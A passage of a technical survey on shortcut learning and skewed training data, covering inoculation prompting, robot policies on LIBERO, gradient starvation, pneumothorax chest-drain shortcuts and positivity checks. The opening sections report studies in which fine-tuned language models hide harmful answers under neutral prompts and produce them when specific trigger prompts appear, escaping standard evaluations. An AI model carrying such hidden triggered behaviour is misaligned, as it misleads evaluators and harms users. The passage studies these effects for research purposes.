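Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, provide data that help separate the two. They fine-tuned models on answers that showed two behaviours at once, with or without a fixed prompt requesting one of them, and then tested all the models under the neutral prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three random seeds, first for training without the fixed prompt, then for training with it.

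| Requested behaviour | Without → with prompt | Other trained behaviour | Without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 72.3 → 56.5 | Introducing itself | 99.6 → 90.2 |
| Capital letters | 90.5 → 9.1 | French | 27.5 → 53.3 |
| Poetic style | 71.6 → 20.2 | Stating its confidence | 85.2 → 71.3 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 86.1 → 69.6 | Historical context | 83.5 → 79.4 |
| Harmful financial advice | 94.5 → 84.2 | Technical terms | 89.5 → 87.6 |
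| Dangerous medical advice | 97.5 → 83.8 | Conditional guidance | 84.8 → 81.5 |

The requested behaviour fell in all six experiments. The behaviour that the prompt did not mention is the better test of the second-bias effect. It fell in five of the six, but by less than ten points in four of those five, and the uncertainty intervals for historical context overlap. The exception was French, which nearly doubled. Keeping the prompt constant seems to tie some of the learning to it, but the prompt's content matters much more.

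Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied constancy more directly by using fixed prompts unrelated to the trained behaviour. Removing these prompts after training could also keep a behaviour from appearing, an effect they call conditionalization. The effect did not occur in their version of the Spanish experiment, where irrelevant prompts weakened neither behaviour.

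A behaviour that disappears when the training prompt is removed may still be in the model. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a model fine-tuned on insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved well under ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" readily brought back harmful answers, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a related method that marks the training prompts with an invented word. After fine-tuning on risky advice, prompts that resembled the training prompts but lacked the invented word raised the rate of harmful answers. Before that fine-tuning, the same prompts and the default prompt all gave the same rate, between 0 and 2%, which suggests that the prompts alone did not cause the increase.

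Ordinary tests can miss the dependence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, so every bad example had a code format and hardly any good ones did. On standard questions unrelated to code, fewer than 0.4% of answers were harmful, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. With a system prompt requesting the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code.

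### Robots trained with objects in fixed places

A constant feature can also cause the opposite problem, where the network fails to respond to a feature it should follow. Suppose a robot arm has to reach for an object at position p, and the model computes its target as b + wp. The correct solution is b = 0 and w = 1. If the object is at p = c in every demonstration, any pair with b + wc = c fits perfectly, and training from zero weights gives w = c²/(1 + c²). With c = 1, moving the object by 10 centimetres moves the reach by only 5. If the designer measures positions from the object's usual place, then c = 0, w stays at zero, and the arm always reaches for that place, even when the object is elsewhere.

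LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, comes close to this arrangement. It has 50 human demonstrations of each task, nearly all with the objects in the same places, and its test scenes differ only slightly from the training scenes. The networks take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes more. Models that had succeeded in over 90% of standard tests had a success rate of zero on many of the changed ones. When the objects' positions changed, two of the three models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely. The third, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time on one of the four groups of tasks.

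The arm's movements are more informative than a drop in success, which could just mean that the new positions are harder to reach. When Zhou and colleagues moved the object a little, the arm headed for the object's old position. When they took the object away, the arm closed on empty air where it had been. In the same task, replacing the instruction with random letters also hardly changed the movement, which suggests that the model was relying on the look of the scene rather than the words.

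Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, measured how success falls with distance. They moved the target object along one axis of the table and ran 200 trials at each distance, both with π0.5 and with their own model, RageVLA. They had trained RageVLA on demonstrations with randomly rearranged objects.

| Displacement | Success, π0.5 | Success, RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 7 cm | 0.91 | 0.98 |
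| 14 cm | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 21 cm | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 28 cm | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 35 cm | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The object was out of the arm's reach in half the trials at 35 centimetres. In the other half, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time and π0.5 never did. Those trials were therefore mostly feasible, so difficulty alone does not explain π0.5's failure. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied positions, because RageVLA also has a different design, with a separate component that gives it a list of object positions. Singh and Kanjilal also trained RageVLA with only one random seed.

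The gradual decline of π0.5 also shows that it did not rely entirely on the old layout. It was trained on a broad range of other data before any LIBERO demonstrations, which may have taught it something about following objects. It does better in tests with milder changes. *LIBERO-Plus*, a second extension of the benchmark, alters seven aspects of a scene, including layout, lighting and camera angle. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds in 84.6% of LIBERO-Plus tests overall.

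The fact that a feature never varied in training does not by itself determine how much a model will depend on it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 97.1% of the unaltered tasks. Its success rate fell to 37.2% when the arm started in a new pose and to 59.7% when the camera angle changed, but only to 92.4% when the table and background had new textures. WorldVLA's success rate fell from 79.1% to 14.5% when the textures changed. Several models also coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target moved.

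## What training does with a feature that varies only rarely

A few examples in which a feature differs from its usual value allow training to separate the feature's effect from that of the bias or another cue. How much these examples change the network depends on how long training runs and what else the network could learn from them.

### An illustration with tumour area

The model from the earlier example adds up evidence of tumour tissue over the whole scan, so its logit depends only on the tumour's area. In the invented numbers used here, healthy scans have a tumour area of 0, and every tumour in training covers 10% of the image.

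Any threshold between 0 and 10% classifies these scans perfectly, but gradient descent approaches only one of them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) points out that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Here that boundary is at 5%, so the model labels a scan healthy when a tumour covers 2% of the image. The same error would occur in every sufficiently long run, whatever the starting weights.

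Including tumours of 2% in the training data moves the halfway point to 1%. In the limit of endless training their number makes no difference, because the margin depends only on the nearest examples. Before that limit, it matters a great deal. Let A be the area in tenths of the image, so that a large tumour has A = 1 and a small one A = 0.2, and let the logit be z = wA + b. The table shows the threshold for 100 healthy scans and 100 tumour scans at several values of w, with b at its best value for each:

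| Small tumours among the 100 | w = 10 | w = 20 | w = 40 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |

At w = 10, a model gives a new small tumour a probability of 0.23 if its training data contained five small tumours, and 0.63 if it contained fifty. The weight w keeps growing during training, but slowly. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues prove for a simple network that the logit grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time. Weight decay can stop the growth and leave the threshold permanently too high.

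Average results would hardly reveal this. With 95 large tumours and 5 small ones in the test set, a model that misses only the small ones still finds 95% of the tumours. If it also classifies 100 healthy scans correctly, its accuracy is 97.5%.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call such unlabelled subgroups *hidden stratification*. One of their examples is a network that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of those the network missed. Subtle fractures, like small tumours, are harder to see however common they are, so their rarity may not explain the lower detection rate.

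### How a common cue uses up the gradient

The area model has only one input. Usually a network has more than one cue available, and the common cases can then stop contributing to the gradient before the network has learned the better cue.

Suppose that one weight acts on a "large mass" cue, present in 95 of 100 tumour scans, and another on a "tumour tissue" cue, present in all 100. When every probability is 0.5, each tumour scan has an error of 0.5, so together the 100 scans contribute 50 to the size of the slope for the tissue weight. If the network learns the mass cue first, scans with large tumours might reach a logit of 4, while those with small tumours fall to −4 along with the healthy scans. Each large tumour then has an error of 0.018, so the 95 of them contribute 1.7, while the five small tumours contribute 4.9. The total has fallen from 50 to 6.6, and about three quarters of it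 comes from the five small tumours.

A linear model with just these two cues would still eventually learn about tissue. A large network could also fit the five scans by memorising their individual details, which would remove the remaining gradient and teach it nothing about other small tumours. Li, Kumar and Pathak describe this as the usual course of shortcut learning, in which the loss on the majority flattens and the model then overfits to the exceptions.

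Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that the most frequent features in a dataset could prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones, and named this effect *gradient starvation*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that share training examples, in a simplified network trained with weight decay and the loss used above.

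*Gradient Starvation* also describes a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use the other coordinate. A few exceptions, in this case points on the wrong side of a line, can therefore determine whether a network learns a second cue, at least when it has no easier way to fit them.

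Li, Kumar and Pathak studied a text classifier trained to detect toxic comments. They tracked the average gradient for majority examples and for a minority group, toxic comments about Black people. The majority gradient soon fell almost to zero, while the minority gradient started high but also decayed.

They then trained the same network architecture to predict the words of a comment given its label, and classified each comment by the label that made its words most probable. The network has to predict the whole text, so it cannot meet this objective with one easy cue, and the gradients did not fade. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 35.7% to 61.4%, although overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. The result is consistent with the gradient explanation, but the new objective also changes how the network weights different evidence, which could also have contributed to the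 improvement.

### Predictive cues and easy cues

In the example above, we assumed that the network learned the mass cue first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies what determines the order in which a network learns cues. It distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, the share of examples in which it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

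They generated datasets with two hidden cues, each mixed into 100 input values, and made one cue more available by multiplying its contribution. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. To measure bias, they compared each network's reliance on the more available cue with that of the best possible classifier, because some reliance on both cues was justified.

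When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when that cue was less predictive. For example, they relied more on an 85% predictive cue than on a 90% predictive one when the first was 64 times as strong in the input. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available cue, and linear models showed little bias.

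Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. They defined a cue's availability as the number of pixels its shape covered. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. For tumours, this gives a large mass an advantage over fine tissue detail, apart from any effect of how often each appears in the training data.

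### How variation affects the speed of learning

Work on image generators measures learning speed more directly. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, define the *concept signal* of a concept as the amount by which the image changes when the concept's value changes:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

where G is the process that turns a list of concept values z into an image. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, on 2,048 images of each of three kinds: large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then requested small blue circles, which the training data did not contain. Speed was the inverse of the number of training steps needed to reach 80% accuracy on this new combination.

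The models learned colour faster when red and blue contrasted more, and size faster when large and small differed more. When one signal was much stronger, the models at first got only that concept right and took longer to produce the new combination, but they did produce it with enough training. A network can therefore seem to have missed a concept with a weak signal when training only stopped too early.

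Concept signal measures how much a change in the feature alters an image, and leaves out how often the feature changes. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, include both. In their simplified task, a model learns to reproduce points drawn from s clusters, each displaced along its own direction. For a linear model, the error along direction p shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to

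aₚ = σₚ² + μₚ²/s,

where μₚ is the distance of that cluster from the origin, which represents the strength of the signal, and σₚ² is the variance along the direction, which represents diversity. This is the exponential rule that Advani and Saxe give, applied to concepts. With two clusters at distances 1 and 2 and very little variance, the rates are about 0.5 and 2.0, so the model learns the stronger concept four times as fast. Raising the standard deviation of the weaker one above about 1.2 would reverse the order. In the experiments, greater diversity did reverse it.

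The same rule shows roughly how much rarity slows learning. A feature that is 1 in a share q of examples and 0 in the rest has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 for a 95–5 split. In a linear model with centred and uncorrelated inputs, the 95–5 split therefore slows learning by a factor of about five.

In deeper models, the output for the unseen combination first moved towards the right answer, then turned towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and finally came back. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a diffusion model. A single test partway through training can therefore be misleading about how the finished network will handle a missing combination.

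Concepts that a network learns slowly may never catch up with the others, and Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) give a reason for this in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output that each change at a single speed during training, and a larger eigenvalue means a higher speed. For linear networks and clustered data, Lim and colleagues show that larger clusters correspond to larger eigenvalues.

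They also work out how much each pattern contributes after training with squared error has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the size of the weight for a cluster with a share π of the data is

π‖μ‖ / (V + π‖μ‖²),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector to the centre and V is the average variance within clusters. Take centres at distance 1 and shares of 0.95 and 0.05. If V is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the common pattern counts about ten times as much as the rare one. If V is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. A rare pattern can thus have nearly the same weight as a common one if its examples are very alike, and very little weight if they are scattered.

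Lim and colleagues also examined nonlinear networks trained on images in which a cue, such as a patch in the corner, matched the label 95% of the time. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mostly on the patch or, in photographs of birds, on the background. This preference could persist even with a training method that limits the margin, so the widest-margin threshold in the tumour example is only part of the explanation.

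### Where the reliance develops in the network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov studied which layers are responsible for a network's reliance on a misleading cue. They used three image datasets, whose cues were a faint digit in the corner, the background, and a person's gender. The cue matched the label in nearly all the skewed training data. Only one image in 128, or one in 16 in a milder version, came from a clean set in which the cue did not predict the label.

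They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on skewed data and the others on clean data, keeping everything else the same. They then measured the error on clean test images. If training an early block on skewed data led the later blocks to rely on the cue, they counted this as *encoding* of the cue. If training the later blocks on clean data could not undo the damage from training an earlier block on skewed data, they counted this as *forgetting* of the proper feature.

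No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of four network designs. The shallow layers contributed most to encoding and the deep layers to forgetting. In networks pretrained on other images, the frequency of the exceptions and the choice of optimiser explained 62.3% of the variation in where forgetting occurred. Skewed data can weaken both a network's representation of the proper feature and its use of that feature, which makes the fault harder to correct by changing only the last layer.

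### When a feature varies together with something else

A count of how often each value occurs can also overstate the useful variation. The robot models described earlier were trained on data with objects in fixed places. A larger dataset can include many places and camera angles but still show each place from only one angle.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. They selected 27 of its sub-datasets, turned the first image of each demonstration into a vector, and measured how widely the vectors in each sub-dataset were spread. The spread was far smaller than in ordinary image collections. The sub-datasets also hardly overlapped, so a model could tell from the scene which one a demonstration came from. In simulation, they asked three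 models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

The paper works out how strongly such a collection ties two features together. Let u be a feature the robot should follow, such as the object's position, and v one it should ignore, such as the camera angle. Within each of two equally large sub-datasets, u and v are independent, but no value occurs in both. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 for independent features and 1 if each determines the other, is then

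I(u, v) = 4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets, in bits. With one position and one angle in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the features determine each other completely. With two equally common positions and angles in each, C is 4 and the value is 0.5. With four of each, it is 0.33. More variety weakens the link but cannot remove it while the sub-datasets have nothing in common. If they overlap completely, the link disappears.

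Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO with three models. They paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions in one sub-dataset, and another range with another set in a second. They then swapped the pairings. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller differences between them generally reduced reliance on camera angle. One model, which had no language input, did not benefit from more object positions.

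More variety could also make matters worse. When the number of camera angles rose from 2 to 10 but each task had its own angle, the success rate of a model called MiniVLA on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero, because the angle had become a better guide to the task.

An experiment with a real robot arm gave a similar result. The model π0 had learned one instruction from one camera angle and a second instruction from another. With the pairings swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time, and human raters gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut behaviour. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both angles, the success rate rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0. The new demonstrations showed only that the camera angle does not determine the task, and did not include the swapped pairings themselves.

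### Chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays

A *pneumothorax* is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who have already received treatment. A classifier that relied on the drain would do worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

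Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this pattern when a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. The pneumothorax cases it missed were often those without drains. The radiologist then labelled which of the test set's pneumothorax cases had drains, and the researchers computed the AUC for each group. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

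They report that 80% of the positive cases had a drain, which is hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If both groups were compared with the same negative cases, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, which is 0.91 rather than 0.87. A share nearer 60% would fit better. The gap between the two groups' AUCs does not depend on this share.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap after new training, with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, because the cases without drains might have been smaller or harder to see, and most of these tests lacked drain labels for the negative cases.

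Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) dealt with both problems in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*. They labelled 3,062 X-rays from one hospital for drains, whether or not the X-ray showed a pneumothorax, and for the size of each pneumothorax. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 74.9% had a drain, compared with 12.7% of those without a pneumothorax. Size does not seem to explain the gap. Among pneumothoraces with a drain, 40% measured under 1 centimetre and 28% over 2 centimetres, compared with 41% and 32% of those without.

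They compared two versions of their own classifier. Radiologists had checked outlines of the collapsed lung for just under half of the positive images used to train the first version, and for all of those used to train the second.

| Cases compared | AUC, first version | AUC, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax without drain against all negatives | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| Pneumothorax with drain against all negatives | 0.767 | 0.892 |

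When the two cues conflicted, with drains only in the negative cases, the first version could no longer tell positive from negative cases at any size. Its AUC reached 0.856 when only the positive cases had drains. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, because changing which negative cases had drains also changed the result. The second version relied less on drains, but it also had training images from other hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

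A drain can also produce a misleading difference between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the proportion of drains.

The latest re-examination found a much smaller gap between images with and without drains, but this may not mean that drains had a weaker effect. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of MedCLIP, a model that had learned from chest X-rays and medical text. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. They had drain labels for the negative images too, and appear to have compared positive images with drains only to negative images with drains,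 and likewise for images without. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help separate the positive cases from the negative ones, so a classifier that relied on drains need not show a large gap.

The labels are also doubtful. An automatic classifier had marked 46% of the negative test images as showing a drain, and Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three labelled "no drain". Their other evidence comes from probes on earlier layers, whose confidence began to differ between images with and without drains only in the last few of 16 blocks. They read this as a sign of a localised shortcut, though it could also reflect differences between the patients.

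### Why skewed data do not guarantee reliance

Pneumothorax classifiers differ in how much they depend on chest tubes. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports a model that performed about as well on images without chest tubes as it did overall. On the same test images, the AUC of the other models fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. The first model's result shows that a classifier can perform well on this task without relying on chest tubes. Because the models differed in design and training data, the comparison does not show why its performance held up when the others' fell.

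The training method can change the outcome on the same data. Li, Kumar and Pathak generated examples with a proper feature that could classify them perfectly, a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand inputs of pure noise. Logistic regression gave substantial weight to the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples. Linear discriminant analysis, which models how the inputs are distributed within each class, gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 examples. When they made the proper feature noisier, logistic regression became the better method.

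Li, Gai and Zhang found that ordinary training choices also affect which feature a network favours. They trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the class. The networks learned colour first, and digit shape became dominant only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the bias towards colour, although the noise carried no information about the class. Smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) weakened the bias.

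A cue also has to be easy enough for the network to extract. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, networks neglected a cue that was much harder to extract than an equally predictive one. Networks can neglect spurious cues too. In an experiment with captions written on photographs, a network sometimes ignored captions that matched the label perfectly. The proportion of large tumours in a dataset, or of drains among its positive cases, therefore indicates where a network could come to rely on a cue, but only a test of the trained network can establish whether it did.

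## Checking the training data and the network for the concept

A check for reliance on a feature can start before anyone alters an input. The training data determine which comparisons the network could have learned from, and its activations may or may not carry information about the feature. The steps go in this order:

1. Count how often each value of the feature occurs in each class of the training data.
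2. Repeat the count jointly with other features that could stand in for it, and mark the empty cells.
3. Make the same tables for the test data and, where possible, for the pretraining data.
4. Judge whether the rare combinations have enough examples to matter.
5. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the feature from the network's activations.
6. Train the same probe on control networks and compare the results.

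### Tabulating tumour size by diagnosis

Take an invented collection of 600 brain scans:

| Diagnosis | No tumour | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 200 | – | – | – |
| Benign tumour | – | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Malignant tumour | – | **0** | 40 | 160 |

The dashes mark combinations that the definitions rule out, since a healthy scan has no tumour of any size. Small malignant tumours do exist, but this collection has none, so their count is zero. A network trained on it could learn that small tumours are always benign, and no training example would contradict that rule.

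The totals don't reveal the gap, because the collection's 90 small tumours and 200 malignant ones both look like ample numbers. Size categories can also hide gaps. If "small" means under 20 millimetres, a table cell with 90 scans may contain only tumours of 17 to 19 millimetres, so it helps to plot the individual sizes for each class.

Pairs of features need the same check. In the robot experiments by Xing and colleagues, object positions and camera angles both varied, but some pairings never occurred. Counting every combination of all the features at once isn't feasible. Ten features with two values each, in two classes, make 2,048 combinations, so 1,000 scans would leave at least 1,048 of them empty. Counting the ten features two at a time is manageable, since there are 45 pairs with eight counts each. Some features also have to be labelled before they can be counted, as the chest drains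 did.

### The positivity condition

In causal inference, the condition that an empty cell breaks has a name, *positivity*. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* writes it as

P(A = a | C) > 0.

Here A is the exposure whose effect we want to know, a is one of its levels, and C stands for the other characteristics that divide people into groups. Every level of the exposure must have some chance of occurring in every group.

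In the tumour scans, the exposure is size, the groups are the diagnoses, and the outcome is the network's output. To estimate how size affects the output for malignant tumours, we would compare the average output for small malignant tumours with the average for large ones. The collection has no small malignant tumours, so we cannot compute the first average. If every tumour in the collection were large, we could not make the comparison for benign tumours either.

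A model fitted to such data will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolation. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a small example of how wrong that estimate can be. Each patient starts with a value L₁ of 0 or 1, and treatment adds 1 to it, so the later value is L₁ + A, where A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Nobody in the observed data is treated, so a rule that gives L₁ for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones fits the data exactly, as the correct rule does. For a treated patient who starts at 1, the correct rule gives 2 and the other gives 0, and no amount of data from untreated patients would show which is right. Similarly, the data can't determine the weight on an input that is always zero.

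*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes two ways to violate positivity. A violation is deterministic if the combination is impossible, such as a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. The effect is undefined for that group. A violation is stochastic if the combination could occur but happens to be rare or absent. The dashes in the tumour table are deterministic violations and need no remedy. The zero may be a stochastic violation, and if so, more scans could fill that cell.

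If 1.5% of malignant tumours at this hospital were small, a sample of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time. The empty cell is therefore compatible with any rate up to roughly 1.5%, including zero. The rate could be zero if, for example, the hospital only scans patients whose tumours already cause symptoms, and then more scans from the same hospital would not fill the cell.

An analyst can also restrict the comparison to the cells that have data, here the medium and large tumours. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that this changes the quantity being estimated. The result would describe the effect of going from medium to large, but not the effect of being small.

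Positivity limits what anyone can estimate from the existing data. An experimenter can still create an image with a combination of features missing from the training data and measure the network's response, but the absence of such images is a reason to doubt that the training data determined that response.

### Why entropy can miss an empty cell

A single number, such as the entropy that Hassanpour and colleagues propose, may be a poor substitute for the table. In the invented collection, 90 of the 400 tumours are small, 120 are medium and 190 are large. The entropy of these sizes is 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three categories, so the sizes look well balanced.

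If the same sizes are spread evenly over the two diagnoses, with 45 small, 60 medium and 95 large tumours in each, the entropy is still 1.05, but the table no longer has an empty cell. Entropy depends only on the column totals, so it can't be used to detect an empty cell.

Computing the entropy separately for each diagnosis catches the extreme case, because a class with only one size has an entropy of zero. It can miss less extreme gaps. The malignant row, with 0, 40 and 160 tumours, has an entropy of 0.50, the same as a row with 5, 26 and 169. A category with a share p contributes −p log p, which approaches zero as p does, so a few examples in a rare category hardly change the entropy, even though they can change the network considerably. In the earlier model based on tumour area, five small tumours among a hundred were enough to lower the detection threshold substantially. The smallest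 count in the table is therefore a more useful summary than the entropy.

### The test data need a table too

A gap in the test data can make a network seem to have learned more than it has. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to tell benign from malignant lung nodules, which are small growths visible on CT scans. The network also predicts eight properties that radiologists use to describe nodules, including internal structure, which can be soft tissue, fluid, fat or air.

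The network's accuracy on internal structure was 100%, but all 158 test nodules labeled for it belonged to the same one of four categories. A program that gave that answer for every image would also have scored 100%. Ali and colleagues state that the result does not establish that the network can tell the four categories apart.

Calcification, the pattern of calcium deposits, is a less extreme case. Four of its six categories occurred in the test set. Accuracy was 89.87%, but balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was 44.93%. Always answering with the most common category would have given a balanced accuracy of 25%, so the network had learned something about calcification, but much less than a reader would infer from the accuracy alone.

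The way researchers select cases can also create gaps in the data. Ali and colleagues classed nodules by the average of several radiologists' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted an average of 2 or less as benign and 4 or more as malignant, and excluded the 1,558 of 2,664 nodules in between. In the test set, the network found all 29 malignant nodules rated above 4, and the six malignant nodules it missed were all rated exactly 4.

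They then ran the trained network on the excluded nodules. For the 165 from patients in the test set, the predicted probability of malignancy rose weakly with the radiologists' rating (rank correlation 0.27). The output was still related to the rating in this gap, probably because the excluded nodules lie between the kinds used in training. There is less reason to expect such a relationship when the gap is at the end of a range, as with the missing small tumours.

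### How many examples are enough

An empty cell is easy to recognise, but there is no general rule for how many examples a cell needs. Some of the best evidence comes from language models whose training text is public. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how often a fact has to appear in the training text before a model represents that kind of fact in a simple form.

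They worked with relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it turns activations s for the name into activations o for the answer. For some relations, a single linear formula approximates this step for nearly every musician:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They call the share of successful edits *causality*, and treat a relation with a value above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. They also counted how often each pair, like "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", occurred in the same stretch of training text.

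Causality was consistently high once the subject and object of the average pair in a relation had occurred together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B (7 billion weights), 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B (1 billion). Larger models may need less exposure, but three models are too few to establish that. In the OLMo models, which had snapshots from different stages of training, the threshold did not depend on the stage. Across relations, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred.

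These thresholds are for a linear representation, and a model can state a fact correctly without one. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, although star and constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average, but causality for this relation was 44%. Merullo and colleagues also observed frequencies rather than varying them, so common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to represent. The figure of 1,000 therefore can't be assumed to hold for tumours.

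A count of labelled examples can also understate a network's exposure to a concept. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained image networks on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for two concepts, snakes and abrupt changes from fine to coarse detail. They estimated how much each training image had contributed to the probe's predictions. When they removed the 10,000 images that had contributed most and retrained the networks, the probes were as accurate as before.

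The highest-ranked images help explain this. For the change in detail, they included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and fur against a smooth one, which nobody would have labeled with that concept. For snakes, an earlier layer depended on images with snake-like textures. But the test was not very sensitive for the change in detail, because it used only 20 images. It also left the probe's own examples in place, so it shows that the networks still produced activations from which a new probe could learn the concept.

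### Frequency, variation and pretraining data

Merullo and colleagues counted occurrences, but a feature can occur very often without varying. A caption that appears on every training image passes any frequency threshold, yet the network is never trained on an image without it. The relations in their study did vary throughout the text, which paired many subjects with many objects.

For a comparison, the rarer value matters most. Suppose we want to know how the average output differs between large and small tumours, and single scans are equally noisy in both groups. The variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

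1/n₁ + 1/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scans in the two groups. With 950 large tumours and 50 small ones, the sum is 0.021. It is also 0.021 with 95 of each. For this comparison, 1,000 skewed scans are therefore worth about as much as 190 evenly divided ones. As the number of small tumours falls to zero, the variance grows without limit, which is the positivity condition again.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes the same difficulty in surveys. Estimating how weekly attendance at religious services affects charitable giving requires data on people who start attending weekly. If few people do, even a large survey may not include enough of them. Besides the number of examples in which the concept changes, it helps to know the concept signal, which is how much that change alters the image.

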